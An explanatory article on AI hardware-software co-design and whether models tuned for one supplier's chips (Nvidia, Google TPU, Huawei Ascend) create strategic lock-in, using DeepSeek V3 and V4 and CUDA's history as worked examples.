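# Hardware-software co-design and strategic lock-in in AI

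## The lock-in claim and the layers between a model and a chip

Hardware-software co-design in artificial intelligence means designing a model, a chip or the software between them to suit the others. The chips are accelerators, processors for the large matrix calculations inside AI models. The main ones are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Co-design lets developers train and run models faster and more cheaply. It has also become a foreign policy issue, because some executives and officials argue that a popular model designed around one country's chips could tie its users to that country's suppliers.

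Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Jensen Huang*. They were discussing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Huang said the day a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation." Patel asked why, since an open model can run on any accelerator. Huang asked him to suppose that DeepSeek had optimized its model for Huawei's architecture, which would put American chips at a disadvantage. The bad news, he said, would be a world in which AI models "run best on non-American hardware."

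Patel saw no evidence that the gaps between accelerators were large enough to stop anyone from switching. Huang answered, "I am the evidence," and challenged him to take a model that developers had optimized for Nvidia and try to run it on something else. Patel replied that American labs already run their models on several kinds of accelerator, and that Anthropic uses GPUs, Trainium and TPUs. Huang agreed but said that switching takes a lot of work. He then turned to the global south and the Middle East, where he cared about how models run "out of the box."

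The two men were partly talking about different buyers. Patel's example is a lab with engineers who can rewrite code for a new chip, while Huang's is a customer abroad who downloads a model and buys whichever chip runs it well on the first day. Huang also sells the chips he is arguing about, and Nvidia's success, which he offered as evidence, may have other causes, such as better chips. The layers between a model and a chip help show what would have to be true for him to be right.

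### One multiplication, layer by layer

A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, so a single multiplication is enough to trace the path. The model holds a passage of text as a table of numbers X, with n rows, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and d columns. It multiplies X by a table of weights W, with d rows and k columns, to get a new table Y:

y_ij = x_i1·w_1j + x_i2·w_2j + … + x_id·w_dj

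Each entry of Y takes d multiplications, and Y has n × k entries. For 1,000 tokens, with d and k both equal to 4,096, this step takes about 16.8 billion multiplications, and it is one of many. The arithmetic doesn't depend on a particular chip, but the layers of software and hardware that carry it out do.

| Layer | Nvidia | Google | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch and JAX, both with native Nvidia support | JAX; PyTorch through an adapter | MindSpore; PyTorch through the adapter torch_npu |
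| Compiler | TorchInductor, a part of PyTorch | XLA | Graph engine in CANN |
| Kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN, CUTLASS | XLA's own output; Pallas for custom kernels | CANN operator libraries; Ascend C for custom kernels |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA runtime, Nvidia driver | Google's TPU runtime and driver | CANN runtime, Ascend driver |
| Matrix hardware | Tensor Cores | Matrix multiply unit | Cube unit |
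| Links between chips | NVLink | Inter-Chip Interconnect | Unified Bus |

The model architecture, the arrangement of calculations that defines a model, sits above all of these layers. The model's developer designs it, and that developer may be the chipmaker, as with Google's Gemini, or a separate company, as with DeepSeek. The developer chooses d, k and the number format, and the shape of W is fixed once training ends. Engineers can replace any layer in the table without changing the weights, but changing the architecture usually requires some retraining.

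**Framework.** Developers write models in a framework, most often PyTorch, where the multiplication is one short line of code. No single chipmaker owns PyTorch. According to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), it is governed by members of the Linux Foundation, including Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei. PyTorch sends the line to the right chip through a component called the dispatcher, which Orenstein's *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (2026) explains by rebuilding it from scratch. Every table of numbers in a program carries labels, such as CPU or CUDA (Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its GPUs). The dispatcher reads the labels and runs the code registered for that operation on that device. First it may apply other steps, such as converting the inputs to 16-bit numbers to speed up matrix multiplication. Where a chip lacks code for an operation, PyTorch can often break the operation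 into simpler ones or fall back on a more generic processor.

The developer's line of code therefore stays the same on every chip, and the work of moving falls on whoever writes the code underneath. This is a lot of work, since PyTorch has more than 3,500 built-in operators, including variants, according to its documentation. PyTorch also reserves a common entry point for new accelerators, which Google's engineers used for an adapter called TorchTPU. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) write in *TorchTPU* that a developer should be able to change the device name to "tpu" and leave the core logic alone. Google had not released the adapter publicly as of May 2026, when the PyTorch developers wrote that it would replace an older one after its release.

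**Compiler.** By default, PyTorch runs one operation at a time. A compiler fuses operations so that the chip can, for example, multiply and then apply the next function to the result without going to memory in between. Basile and colleagues report that fusing operations on the fly made programs on TPUs between 50 and more than 100 percent faster than running them one at a time. Google's compiler, XLA, turns a whole program into instructions for the TPU, and Huawei's graph engine does similar work for Ascend. But Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, found nothing on Ascend's path for serving models that compiles new kernels on demand, as TorchInductor can. Kernels there come from a library or are compiled in advance, and a matrix shape that neither covers falls back to running one operation at a time.

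A kernel is the small program that performs the matrix multiplication itself. On Nvidia chips it usually comes from a library, and Nvidia's *cuBLAS* page advertises matrix multiplication tuned for the sizes that deep-learning models use. Developers don't see the choice of kernel. In *Performance Issue*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user of Nvidia's A100 chip found that PyTorch programs ran a kernel labelled for an older generation and that the newer kernel performed better. The reply was that rules inside cuBLAS select the kernel, not PyTorch. Google relies more on the compiler and uses hand-written kernels for what the compiler cannot yet optimize. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) gives two examples: new attention mechanisms and custom mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA,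 runs from an adapter for frameworks at the top, through operator and communication libraries, to the driver at the bottom, according to Huawei's own outline.

**Runtime and driver.** The runtime reserves memory on the chip and queues the kernels. The driver connects the operating system to the hardware. On Ascend, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), it initializes the device, allocates its resources and schedules commands. This layer seldom affects which models run well, but no other layer works without it, and only the chipmaker is well placed to write it.

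**Chip.** The three companies build different specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. In a TPU, thousands of multiply-and-add units form a grid. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* page, the chip loads the weights into the grid, then passes each result directly to the neighbouring unit without accessing memory until the multiplication is finished. A grid of 128 by 128 units does about 16,000 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle, so the example above would occupy it for about a million cycles if no unit were idle. An Ascend core pairs a "cube" unit for blocks of matrices with vector units for everything else. Nvidia places its Tensor Cores inside a more general processor.

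Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the Nvidia and Ascend versions in *Ascend to Science*. At this level the two look alike. Both load a block of each matrix into fast memory near the circuit, multiply the blocks and write the result back. But the programmer on Ascend has to control more of the placement and movement of data explicitly, so they conclude that efficient code often needs restructuring for Ascend rather than line-by-line translation. They study scientific computing, which suits these chips less well than language models do, so the difficulty they report is probably towards the upper end of the range.

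**Links.** A large model does not fit on one chip. One of Yu's models took about 540 gigabytes, while each Ascend card has 64 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore cut W into blocks, give one to each chip, and have the chips exchange their partial results. The exchange can take as long as the arithmetic, and the suppliers have wired their systems differently. Nvidia's account of the Vera Rubin platform describes racks in which 72 GPUs all communicate with one another, each at 3.6 terabytes per second. Google connects each TPU to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid that wraps around at the edges, in systems of up to 9,216 chips. Huawei connects 384 Ascend chips through switches, so that any chip can reach any other.

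Nvidia and Google both use "co-design" for this whole stack of layers. For Nvidia, it means that one company plans processors, networking, software, power and cooling as a single system. Gupta and Krishnan use it to mean that Google treats thousands of linked TPUs as one supercomputer, with a compiler that Google's engineers built for that hardware. The lock-in claim also applies the word to a model, which may come from a different company and which anyone can download.

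### Three meanings of "made for" a chip

People who say a model is made for a chip may mean that it runs only on that chip, that it runs best on that chip, or that its developers tuned it for that chip before others.

The claim that a model "runs only" on one chip is about functional portability, which is whether a program runs correctly on another chip, at any speed. Weights are just numbers, which work on any processor. A kernel written in CUDA for Tensor Cores, however, will not run unmodified on an Ascend cube unit. Exclusivity in this sense is a property of the implementation, and it lasts until someone writes the missing kernels for the other chip. That delay can still be a problem for a buyer who wants to use the model now.

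"Runs best" concerns performance portability, whether the program comes close to the speed that the other chip can reach. Basile and colleagues give the example of attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Attention divides its work among "heads," which developers often make 64 wide, but current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. A model with 64-wide heads gives correct answers on a TPU but leaves some of the chip's capacity unused. Better software can recover only part of this loss, because the cause is in the model's architecture. In other cases the cause is a missing or slow kernel, and the disadvantage shrinks as programmers write or improve kernels. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts more weight on software causes, which it identifies as the largest practical barrier to adopting hardware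 other than GPUs. "Best" also needs a measure, because the fastest chip for a model may not be the cheapest per token.

"Tuned first" describes only the order of tuning. DeepSeek's V4 models, released in the same month as the interview, are the obvious example. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that DeepSeek had adapted V4 for Huawei's most advanced Ascend chips and given early access to Huawei and other Chinese companies while withholding the model from American chipmakers. That is close to the event Huang had warned about. But Cheng (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia*, noted that DeepSeek's technical report covers both Nvidia and Ascend chips in its hardware validation. Nvidia immediately offered the larger model, V4-Pro, on its own service. Nvidia's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* page gives 23 April 2026 as the release date both on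 that service and on Hugging Face, where people can download the weights.

Early tuning did not make V4 easy to run on Ascend either. The CloudMatrix384 paper, written before V4, calls moving existing programs to Huawei's platform "almost friction-free." But Yu, who deployed two versions of the smaller V4-Flash on sixteen Ascend 910 chips, had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's plugin for vLLM, a widely used inference engine (the software that serves a trained model to users). Several faults came from combinations of features that the plugin's reference deployment had never used. After the repairs, the version with image input matched or exceeded its reference scores on standard tests. This is one engineer's experience with an older chip than the one DeepSeek had tuned for, but it suggests that a model described as supported may still take work to run.

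### The claim in five steps

The work Yu did is an example of a switching cost, the one-time expense, labour and risk of moving to another supplier. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, lists code rewrites, uncertainty about performance and the loss of optimised libraries as the main switching costs for a developer leaving Nvidia. A user is locked in when such costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. If a rival's chips would save a company $10 million over their lifetime, the company is locked in if moving would cost $15 million, but not if it would cost $5 million. A user who stays because the current chips are better is not locked in, which is one reason market share alone is weak evidence of lock-in.

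Strategic dependence is the narrower case of lock-in that a foreign government can use to apply pressure, for instance by stopping chip sales or threatening to. A company can be firmly locked in to a supplier in its own country without being strategically dependent.

With these terms, the claim that a popular model could tie other countries to one country's hardware comes apart into five steps:

1. **Fit.** The model's design suits one supplier's chips so well that it runs markedly better on them than on others.
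2. **Software.** The compilers, kernels and tools for those chips deepen the advantage, and rivals do not soon catch up.
3. **Adoption.** Many people and organisations choose the model, and enough of them run it on hardware that they buy or rent for the purpose.
4. **Dependence on the supplier.** Having bought the chips, they face switching costs high enough to keep them there when a better offer comes.
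5. **Political use.** The supplier's government is able and willing to exploit their position, and they cannot escape quickly enough to blunt the threat.

The claim holds only if every step holds, so it is less certain than any single step. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only an illustration, and most of the steps are matters of degree. The steps also need different kinds of evidence. Benchmarks and engineering records bear on fit and software, while adoption, dependence and political use require evidence about buyers and governments. The sections below examine the steps in order, beginning with how a model's design comes to fit a particular chip.

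## How a model's design comes to fit a particular chip

A model's design can favour one chip over another through the format of its numbers, the memory it needs while running, and the data it sends between chips. DeepSeek has described its choices on all three in unusual detail. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, explains how the company built V3 around the 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs on which it trained the model. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on the next generation, covers two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion.

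### Number formats

Accelerators multiply short numbers faster than long ones. The common 16-bit format, BF16, takes two bytes per number, FP8 takes one, and FP4 takes half a byte. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a reference page on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, lists each chip's peak speed as 2,500 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in BF16, 5,000 in FP8 and 10,000 in FP4. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and travel faster between chips.

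The drawback is lower precision. The FP4 numbers in V4 have one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so they can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To make so few values useful, each small group of numbers is multiplied by a shared scale. In MXFP4, the variant DeepSeek chose, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. If the scale is 1/64, a stored 3 stands for 3/64, or about 0.047.

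MXFP4 belongs to the microscaling (MX) family, an open standard that Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and other companies published in 2023. Nvidia also has its own variant, NVFP4, with groups of 16 and a finer scale. Huawei has HiF4, which Lockwood's *Ascend 910* describes as proprietary. A chip reaches its top speed only in formats it has circuits for. A model trained for NVFP4 would therefore run fastest on recent Nvidia chips, and one trained for HiF4 on recent Ascend chips.

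DeepSeek's V3 shows that a model can fit badly even on the chip its developers used. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was the first large open model trained in FP8, and in tests on two earlier models FP8 reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with BF16. But the H800 had two weaknesses in FP8. It kept only 13 fraction bits of the running sum when adding up products, which made training large models less stable. It also could not apply the shared scales inside its matrix circuits, so it had to move partial results to its general-purpose cores for scaling. The DeepSeek team asked chipmakers to fix both, and cited the microscaling support in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as a good example of the second fix.

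In August 2025 DeepSeek chose a number format with unreleased chips in mind. Its WeChat post on the V3.1 model mentioned a "UE8M0 FP8" scale, and Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* reports that the company added in a comment that the format was designed for the coming generation of domestic chips. In the American press, the headline of Goldman (2025), *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, called the model "optimized for Chinese chips." The Hangzhou government's *China's DeepSeek drops upgraded V3.1 model optimized for Chinese-made chips* (2025) noted that DeepSeek had not named any chip or manufacturer.

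The name UE8M0 means that the shared scale is unsigned, with eight exponent bits and no fraction bits. Such a scale is always a power of two, so a chip can apply it by adjusting exponents, without extra multiplication. The microscaling standard prescribes the same scale, so the format suited the upcoming Chinese chips while remaining compatible with Nvidia's newest ones. In *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025), Trivium China interpreted the comment as a prompt to Chinese chipmakers and thought that the markets had misunderstood it. That interpretation fits Huawei's chips at the time. The Ascend 910 has no FP8 circuits, while Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend 950 NPU Architecture Deep Dive* lists FP8 and MXFP8 among the formats of the 950PR, which went into mass production in March 2026.

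DeepSeek went further with V4 and stored the weights of its experts in FP4. During the last stage of training, it rounded these weights to FP4 at every step so that the model learned to tolerate the rounding. On existing chips this mainly saves memory, because multiplying an FP4 number by an FP8 number is no faster than multiplying two FP8 numbers. DeepSeek expects that future hardware could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

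A user whose chip lacks FP4 can still run the model by converting its FP4 weights to FP8, which has two more exponent bits. DeepSeek checked that this conversion is lossless. The converted weights take twice the memory but produce the same results. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that at V4-Pro's release, most of the tested Nvidia set-ups ran the original mix of FP4 and FP8, but Nvidia's older H200 and AMD's MI355X ran other versions. AMD's engineers soon got FP4 working by writing new kernels.

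Moving to a chip without FP8 is harder, but Huawei has done it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes how Huawei engineers converted DeepSeek-R1, which was trained in FP8, to the 8-bit integer format INT8 for the Ascend 910. The converted model's accuracy was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. So far, developers on other chips have needed extra memory or conversion work because of a model's number format, but they have still been able to run the model.

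### Memory

A language model stores a "key" and a "value" vector for every earlier token in each layer, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. This store, called the KV cache, can become too large for the chip's memory when the document is long.

*DeepSeek-V4* uses as its baseline a common design that stores eight pairs of key and value vectors per token in each layer. Each vector is 128 numbers wide and stored in BF16, so one token takes 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer. In a model with 61 layers, as V4-Pro has, a million tokens would take about 250 gigabytes. The two-die Ascend 910 in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system has about 128 gigabytes of memory and a GB200 chip has 186, so neither could hold the cache for even one conversation of that length.

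V4 alternates between two kinds of layer that compress the cache. The first merges every four tokens into one entry, and each new token then looks only at the most relevant entries, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry. An entry has 512 numbers, which serve as both key and value. DeepSeek keeps 64 of these numbers in BF16 and the other 448 in FP8, which makes 576 bytes. The arithmetic per token is then:

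- First kind of layer: 576 ÷ 4 = 144 bytes, plus 16 bytes for a small index that finds the relevant entries, or 160 bytes in all.
- Second kind of layer: 576 ÷ 128 = 4.5 bytes.

The average is about 82 bytes, which is 2% of 4,096 and matches the figure DeepSeek reports for a context of one million tokens. The cache for that context shrinks from about 250 gigabytes to about 5, small enough to fit on any current data-centre accelerator.

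DeepSeek began shrinking the cache well before V4. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 needed about 70 kilobytes of cache per token, against 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This saving doesn't depend on whose chip holds the cache. But most inference engines manage the cache in equal blocks, while V4's layers produce entries of different kinds at different rates, so DeepSeek had to design a new cache layout and a matching attention kernel. Engineers have to do the same on every other chip.

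### Traffic between chips

V4-Pro has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends every token to six of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. Together, the experts are too big for one chip, so engineers spread them over many. Spreading them widely also saves time, because a chip that holds only one or two experts reads their weights from memory once and applies them to tokens from all the other chips. With R1, Huawei's engineers went as far as placing one expert on each of 320 processor dies.

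But each chip must send its tokens' vectors to the chips that hold the chosen experts (the dispatch) and later receive the results (the combine). Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the speed of the links between chips could limit a model the size of V3, assuming that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. Over a network card that carries 50 gigabytes per second, the two transfers take about 121 microseconds per layer. Even if computation took no extra time, that would limit the model to a theoretical maximum of about 67 tokens per second for each user. Over the links inside a GB200 rack, at 900 gigabytes per second, the transfers take under 7 microseconds, and the maximum rises to about 1,200.

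V4 communicates and computes at the same time. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, which it calls waves. While a chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. Communication then adds no time, as long as it finishes no later than the computation.

That proviso gives a simple condition on the chip. Let C be the chip's peak compute in operations per second and B the speed of its links in bytes per second. Let V_comp be the number of operations the work requires and V_comm the number of bytes it moves. The computation takes V_comp/C seconds and the communication V_comm/B seconds, so communication stays hidden when:

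V_comm/B ≤ V_comp/C, or equivalently C/B ≤ V_comp/V_comm

The right-hand side depends only on the model. DeepSeek writes h for the length of a token's vector and d for the inner width of an expert. For V4-Pro, h is 7,168 and d is 3,072. One visit by one token to one expert requires:

- **Computation.** An expert consists of three matrices with h × d entries each. Multiplying a vector by one of them takes h × d multiplications and about as many additions, or 2hd operations. Three matrices take 6hd, about 132 million.
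- **Communication.** The token's vector travels out in FP8, which takes h bytes, and the result returns in BF16, which takes 2h bytes. The total is 3h, about 21,500 bytes.

The h cancels, so 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d. For V4-Pro, communication stays hidden if the chip does at most 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 operations for every byte its links can carry, so each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 TFLOP/s of compute.

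The table applies this condition to one Nvidia and one Huawei system. The Nvidia rows use FP8, the precision in which V4's experts effectively compute. The Ascend 910 has no FP8, so its row uses INT8, which also takes one byte per number.

| System and link | Peak compute per chip | Link speed per chip, one way | Operations per byte | Limit of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, inside the rack | 5,000 TFLOP/s (FP8) | 900 GB/s | about 5,600 | Met |
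| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, between racks | 5,000 TFLOP/s (FP8) | 50 GB/s | 100,000 | Exceeded 16 times over |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384, inside and between its 16 racks | about 1,500 TFLOP/s (INT8) | about 390 GB/s | about 3,800 | Met |

Nvidia lists twice as much FP8 compute for the GB200 rack as SemiAnalysis does, apparently because Nvidia's figure includes the gain from skipping zeros in the data. The SemiAnalysis figure suits V4 better because V4's experts are not full of zeros. The Huawei compute figure is derived from the speed and efficiency that the CloudMatrix384 paper reports for R1. It agrees with SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which estimates 300,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 for all 384 chips, since INT8 runs at about twice the speed of BF16. The link speed comes from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Detailed Specs Comparison (2025‑2028 Roadmap)*, which gives 784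 gigabytes per second without saying whether this covers one direction or both. The ratio in the table is based on both. If the figure covers only one direction, the ratio falls to about 1,900, and the Huawei system meets the condition even more easily.

Nvidia's system meets the condition inside the rack by only about 10%. Links seldom reach their rated speed (DeepSeek got about 80% of it on the H800), but kernels seldom reach peak compute either, so the real balance could fall on either side. Between racks, Nvidia's system falls far short of the condition. Huawei's system has no such drop in bandwidth at the edge of a rack, because one network joins all 16 racks, and the bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below the bandwidth within one. Communication beyond the 384-chip system would run into the same problem, since each chip would need about 245 gigabytes per second to the outside,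 roughly five times what the network card in Nvidia's rack provides.

DeepSeek's choice of expert width determines which systems meet the limit. V4-Flash has narrower experts (d = 2,048), so its limit is 4,096. By the peak figures above, the Huawei system still meets that limit and the Nvidia rack does not. Nvidia's chip would spend about 36% longer on transfers than on arithmetic. It would still finish each expert's work about two and a half times as fast as the Ascend chip, because it has more than three times the compute. A model can therefore be better balanced on one chip and still run faster on another.

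The newest Ascend chips have far more link capacity than V4-Pro's expert layers need. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct* puts the Ascend 950's link speed at 2 terabytes per second. Converge Digest's figures for a planned Huawei cluster imply about 1,000 TFLOP/s of FP8 per chip. That gives 500 to 1,000 operations per byte, depending on how Huawei counts the link speed. DeepSeek's report advises chipmakers to aim for the balance point, because bandwidth beyond it brings diminishing returns. If chipmakers follow that advice, Huawei's main hardware strength becomes less useful for models like V4, at least in this part of the calculation. Other work, such as splitting a single matrix across several chips, may still use the spare bandwidth.

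The H800's links shaped the V3 model itself. They were about four times as fast inside a server as between servers. To use them well, DeepSeek divided V3's 256 experts into eight groups, put each group on one server, and restricted every token to experts in at most four groups. It could then send a token once to each server and pass copies along the faster internal links. This restriction is part of the trained model, and it results partly from an American export rule. V4 dropped it, which suggests that even a chip-specific design built into the training can disappear within a generation.

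### What a rewrite can change

For the lock-in claim, it matters whether a design choice is built into the model's weights or exists only in code. A user who moves V4 to a new chip inherits the choices in the weights but can replace those in the code.

| Design choice in V4 | Where it lives | What someone moving to another chip can do |
|---|---|---|
| Width and number of experts | Weights | Nothing short of retraining |
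| Compressed attention | Weights | Keep the memory savings, but write kernels for it |
| FP4 precision of the experts | Weights | Convert exactly to FP8, or to another format with some risk to accuracy |
| Fused kernel for experts | Code | Rewrite it for the new chip |
| Placement of experts and order of waves | Code | Choose again to suit the new links |
| Layout of the KV cache | Code | Redesign it |

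By this division, the parts of V4 that remain after a rewrite are fairly neutral between chip suppliers. The expert width sets a ratio that both Nvidia's and Huawei's systems can meet for V4-Pro. Compressed attention saves memory on any chip, and the FP4 format comes from an open standard. V4's attention heads are 512 numbers wide, which happens to suit Google's TPUs because it is a multiple of 128 and 256, the sizes at which they work best, though no one says DeepSeek designed the model for TPUs.

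Conversely, a model from a Chinese developer can break Nvidia's own code. Shan and colleagues found that TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine, contained a V4 kernel that only worked with token vectors of 4,096 numbers. V4-Flash has vectors of that length, but V4-Pro's have 7,168. Nvidia's engineers first removed the check that raised the error, but the engine then produced corrupted text. Shan's team fixed the problem in the code and left the model's weights unchanged.

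A model and a chip fit most closely when the model's weights are built into the chip's circuits. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, makes chips this way, each for one particular model, and its first product is built for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Such a chip is very fast because it does not have to fetch weights from separate memory, but a customer who wants a different model needs a different chip. Llama does not depend on the chip, since anyone can download its weights and run them on a GPU.

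### The hardware lottery

Developers adapt individual models to existing chips, but over several generations, chips also influence which kinds of model developers try at all. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery": a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better.

Hooker's main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled large matrix multiplications too slowly to train networks with many layers. The breakthrough came when researchers turned to GPUs, which chipmakers had developed for video games. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Hooker also describes ideas that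 may now be losing out because of the available hardware. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication.

DeepSeek's LogFMT, an 8-bit number format that spaces its values on a logarithmic scale, is a small example of the hardware lottery. In tests on models of about 7 billion weights, it gave better training accuracy than the standard FP8 variants, and DeepSeek's engineers planned to use it for the data that chips send one another. But the H800, which supports FP8, has no circuits for converting to and from LogFMT. The conversion would have added 50 to 100% overhead to communication, so the engineers dropped the format.

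Developers also influence chip design by telling chipmakers what they want. Besides the balance between compute and bandwidth, DeepSeek asks in the V4 report for more power headroom, since its fused kernels load the processor, memory and links at the same time. It also asks for faster signalling between chips. For future models, DeepSeek suggests replacing the function inside each expert with a simpler one that needs no exponentials or divisions, so that the matrix circuits never have to wait for it. This would change the architecture slightly to suit current accelerators.

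Whether the hardware lottery still matters is disputed. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out both sides on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. One view is that the lottery has ended, since almost everyone now uses matrix machines and ideas compete on equal terms. The other is that this uniformity hides the problem, since different kinds of hardware go unsupported because nobody uses them, which in turn keeps people from using them. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg lean towards the second view and favour making today's accelerators more general.

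Their disagreement is about matrix machines as a class, so the lottery gives only limited support to the claim about countries. The strongest fit in AI is between large language models and chips that multiply matrices quickly, and Nvidia, Google and Huawei all make such chips. For the lottery to tie a model to one country, the suppliers' chips would have to diverge and developers would have to tailor their models to them. Proprietary 4-bit formats could be the start of this. If Chinese laboratories trained mainly for HiF4 and American ones mainly for NVFP4, each group's models would be at a small disadvantage on the other's chips. V4 uses the open MXFP4 format instead.

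### Designing for weaker hardware

A model designed with Chinese chips in mind may also run well on American ones, although Huang assumes it will run worse. Chinese developers have had to work with slower links, and many Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's. A design that needs less from the hardware should run acceptably on more kinds of hardware, including the best.

V3 and V4 give this argument some support. The compressed cache lets chips with modest memory handle million-token contexts, and overlapping communication with computation lowers the link speed a system needs. Zhao and colleagues report that an inference engine called KTransformers could run the whole of V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that cost about $10,000 and had one consumer GPU, which they credit to the mixture-of-experts design. Although DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, Huawei's engineers were able to run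 R1, which has the same architecture, across hundreds of Ascend dies.

A model that demands less of its hardware can still run better on some systems than on others. Shan and colleagues found that Nvidia's rack-scale systems served V4-Pro better than its eight-chip servers, because the traffic between experts stayed on the rack's fast links. They also say that DeepSeek designed V4 partly to run on Ascend, yet report that it ran on Nvidia chips at release with little trouble. These claims are compatible, since a design whose main demands are low can be made with one chip in mind and still work on another.

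DeepSeek says that it validated the overlapping scheme on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips. On general workloads, the scheme ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions that did not fuse communication and computation, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most. These results show that DeepSeek had working code for both chips, but not whether the scheme helps one more than the other, because the report does not separate the figures by supplier.

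DeepSeek published code with its report only for Nvidia chips. It released a CUDA version of the fused kernel, MegaMoE, in its open-source library DeepGEMM. Outside engineers with Nvidia chips could download the kernel immediately, while those with Ascend chips could read how the scheme works but had to get an Ascend kernel from Huawei or write one.

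## How CUDA became hard to leave

DeepSeek's choice to publish its expert kernel only in CUDA was ordinary. Most people who might reuse a kernel have Nvidia chips, so developers usually write for Nvidia first. Every new piece of CUDA code then gives the next buyer a small reason to choose Nvidia. The second step of the lock-in claim, in which software deepens the fit between models and chips, depends on cycles like this one. Nvidia's cycle has run for nearly twenty years, long enough to see how it started and why rivals did not stop it.

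### From gaming cards to PyTorch

Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released it the next year. Scientists had already tried to use graphics chips for general calculation, but they had to express the work as drawing operations, storing their numbers as images and reading the answer from the pixels. CUDA let them write a kernel in C with a few added keywords, and Nvidia's compiler translated it for the chip.

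A new platform needs programs to attract buyers and buyers to attract programmers. *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* (McMahon, 2025) describes how Nvidia overcame this problem. It built CUDA support into the gaming cards it was already selling, gave the software away without publishing the source code, started a developer conference, and had its engineers help scientists move their programs to GPUs. A student with a gaming computer could learn CUDA at no extra cost. The strategy was expensive because every card carried circuits that most gamers never used. Huang told Patel that the company lost money on CUDA for most of CUDA's twenty years.

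Universities spread the platform further. In 2007 David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu taught a CUDA course at the University of Illinois, and in 2010 they published a textbook based on it, *Programming Massively Parallel Processors*. Many graduates learned parallel programming and CUDA together, so a company that moves to another platform has to retrain them.

Nvidia also wrote kernel libraries such as cuBLAS and, from 2014, cuDNN for neural networks. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (Abraham and Okoli, 2026) gives an idea of how much speed such a library can add. Its fairly simple matrix multiplication, written in CUDA for Nvidia's T4 chip, ran at 0.72 trillion operations per second, while cuBLAS reaches about 8 trillion on the same chip. The paper's kernel lacked several standard techniques, so an expert could close much of the gap, but that takes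 time and skills few companies have. Users who move to a chip without a comparable library may get only a fraction of its advertised speed.

The libraries and the gaming cards were in place when deep learning took off. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a competition to classify photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards, using CUDA code that Krizhevsky wrote and then published. Other researchers built on code like his, so they needed Nvidia cards too.

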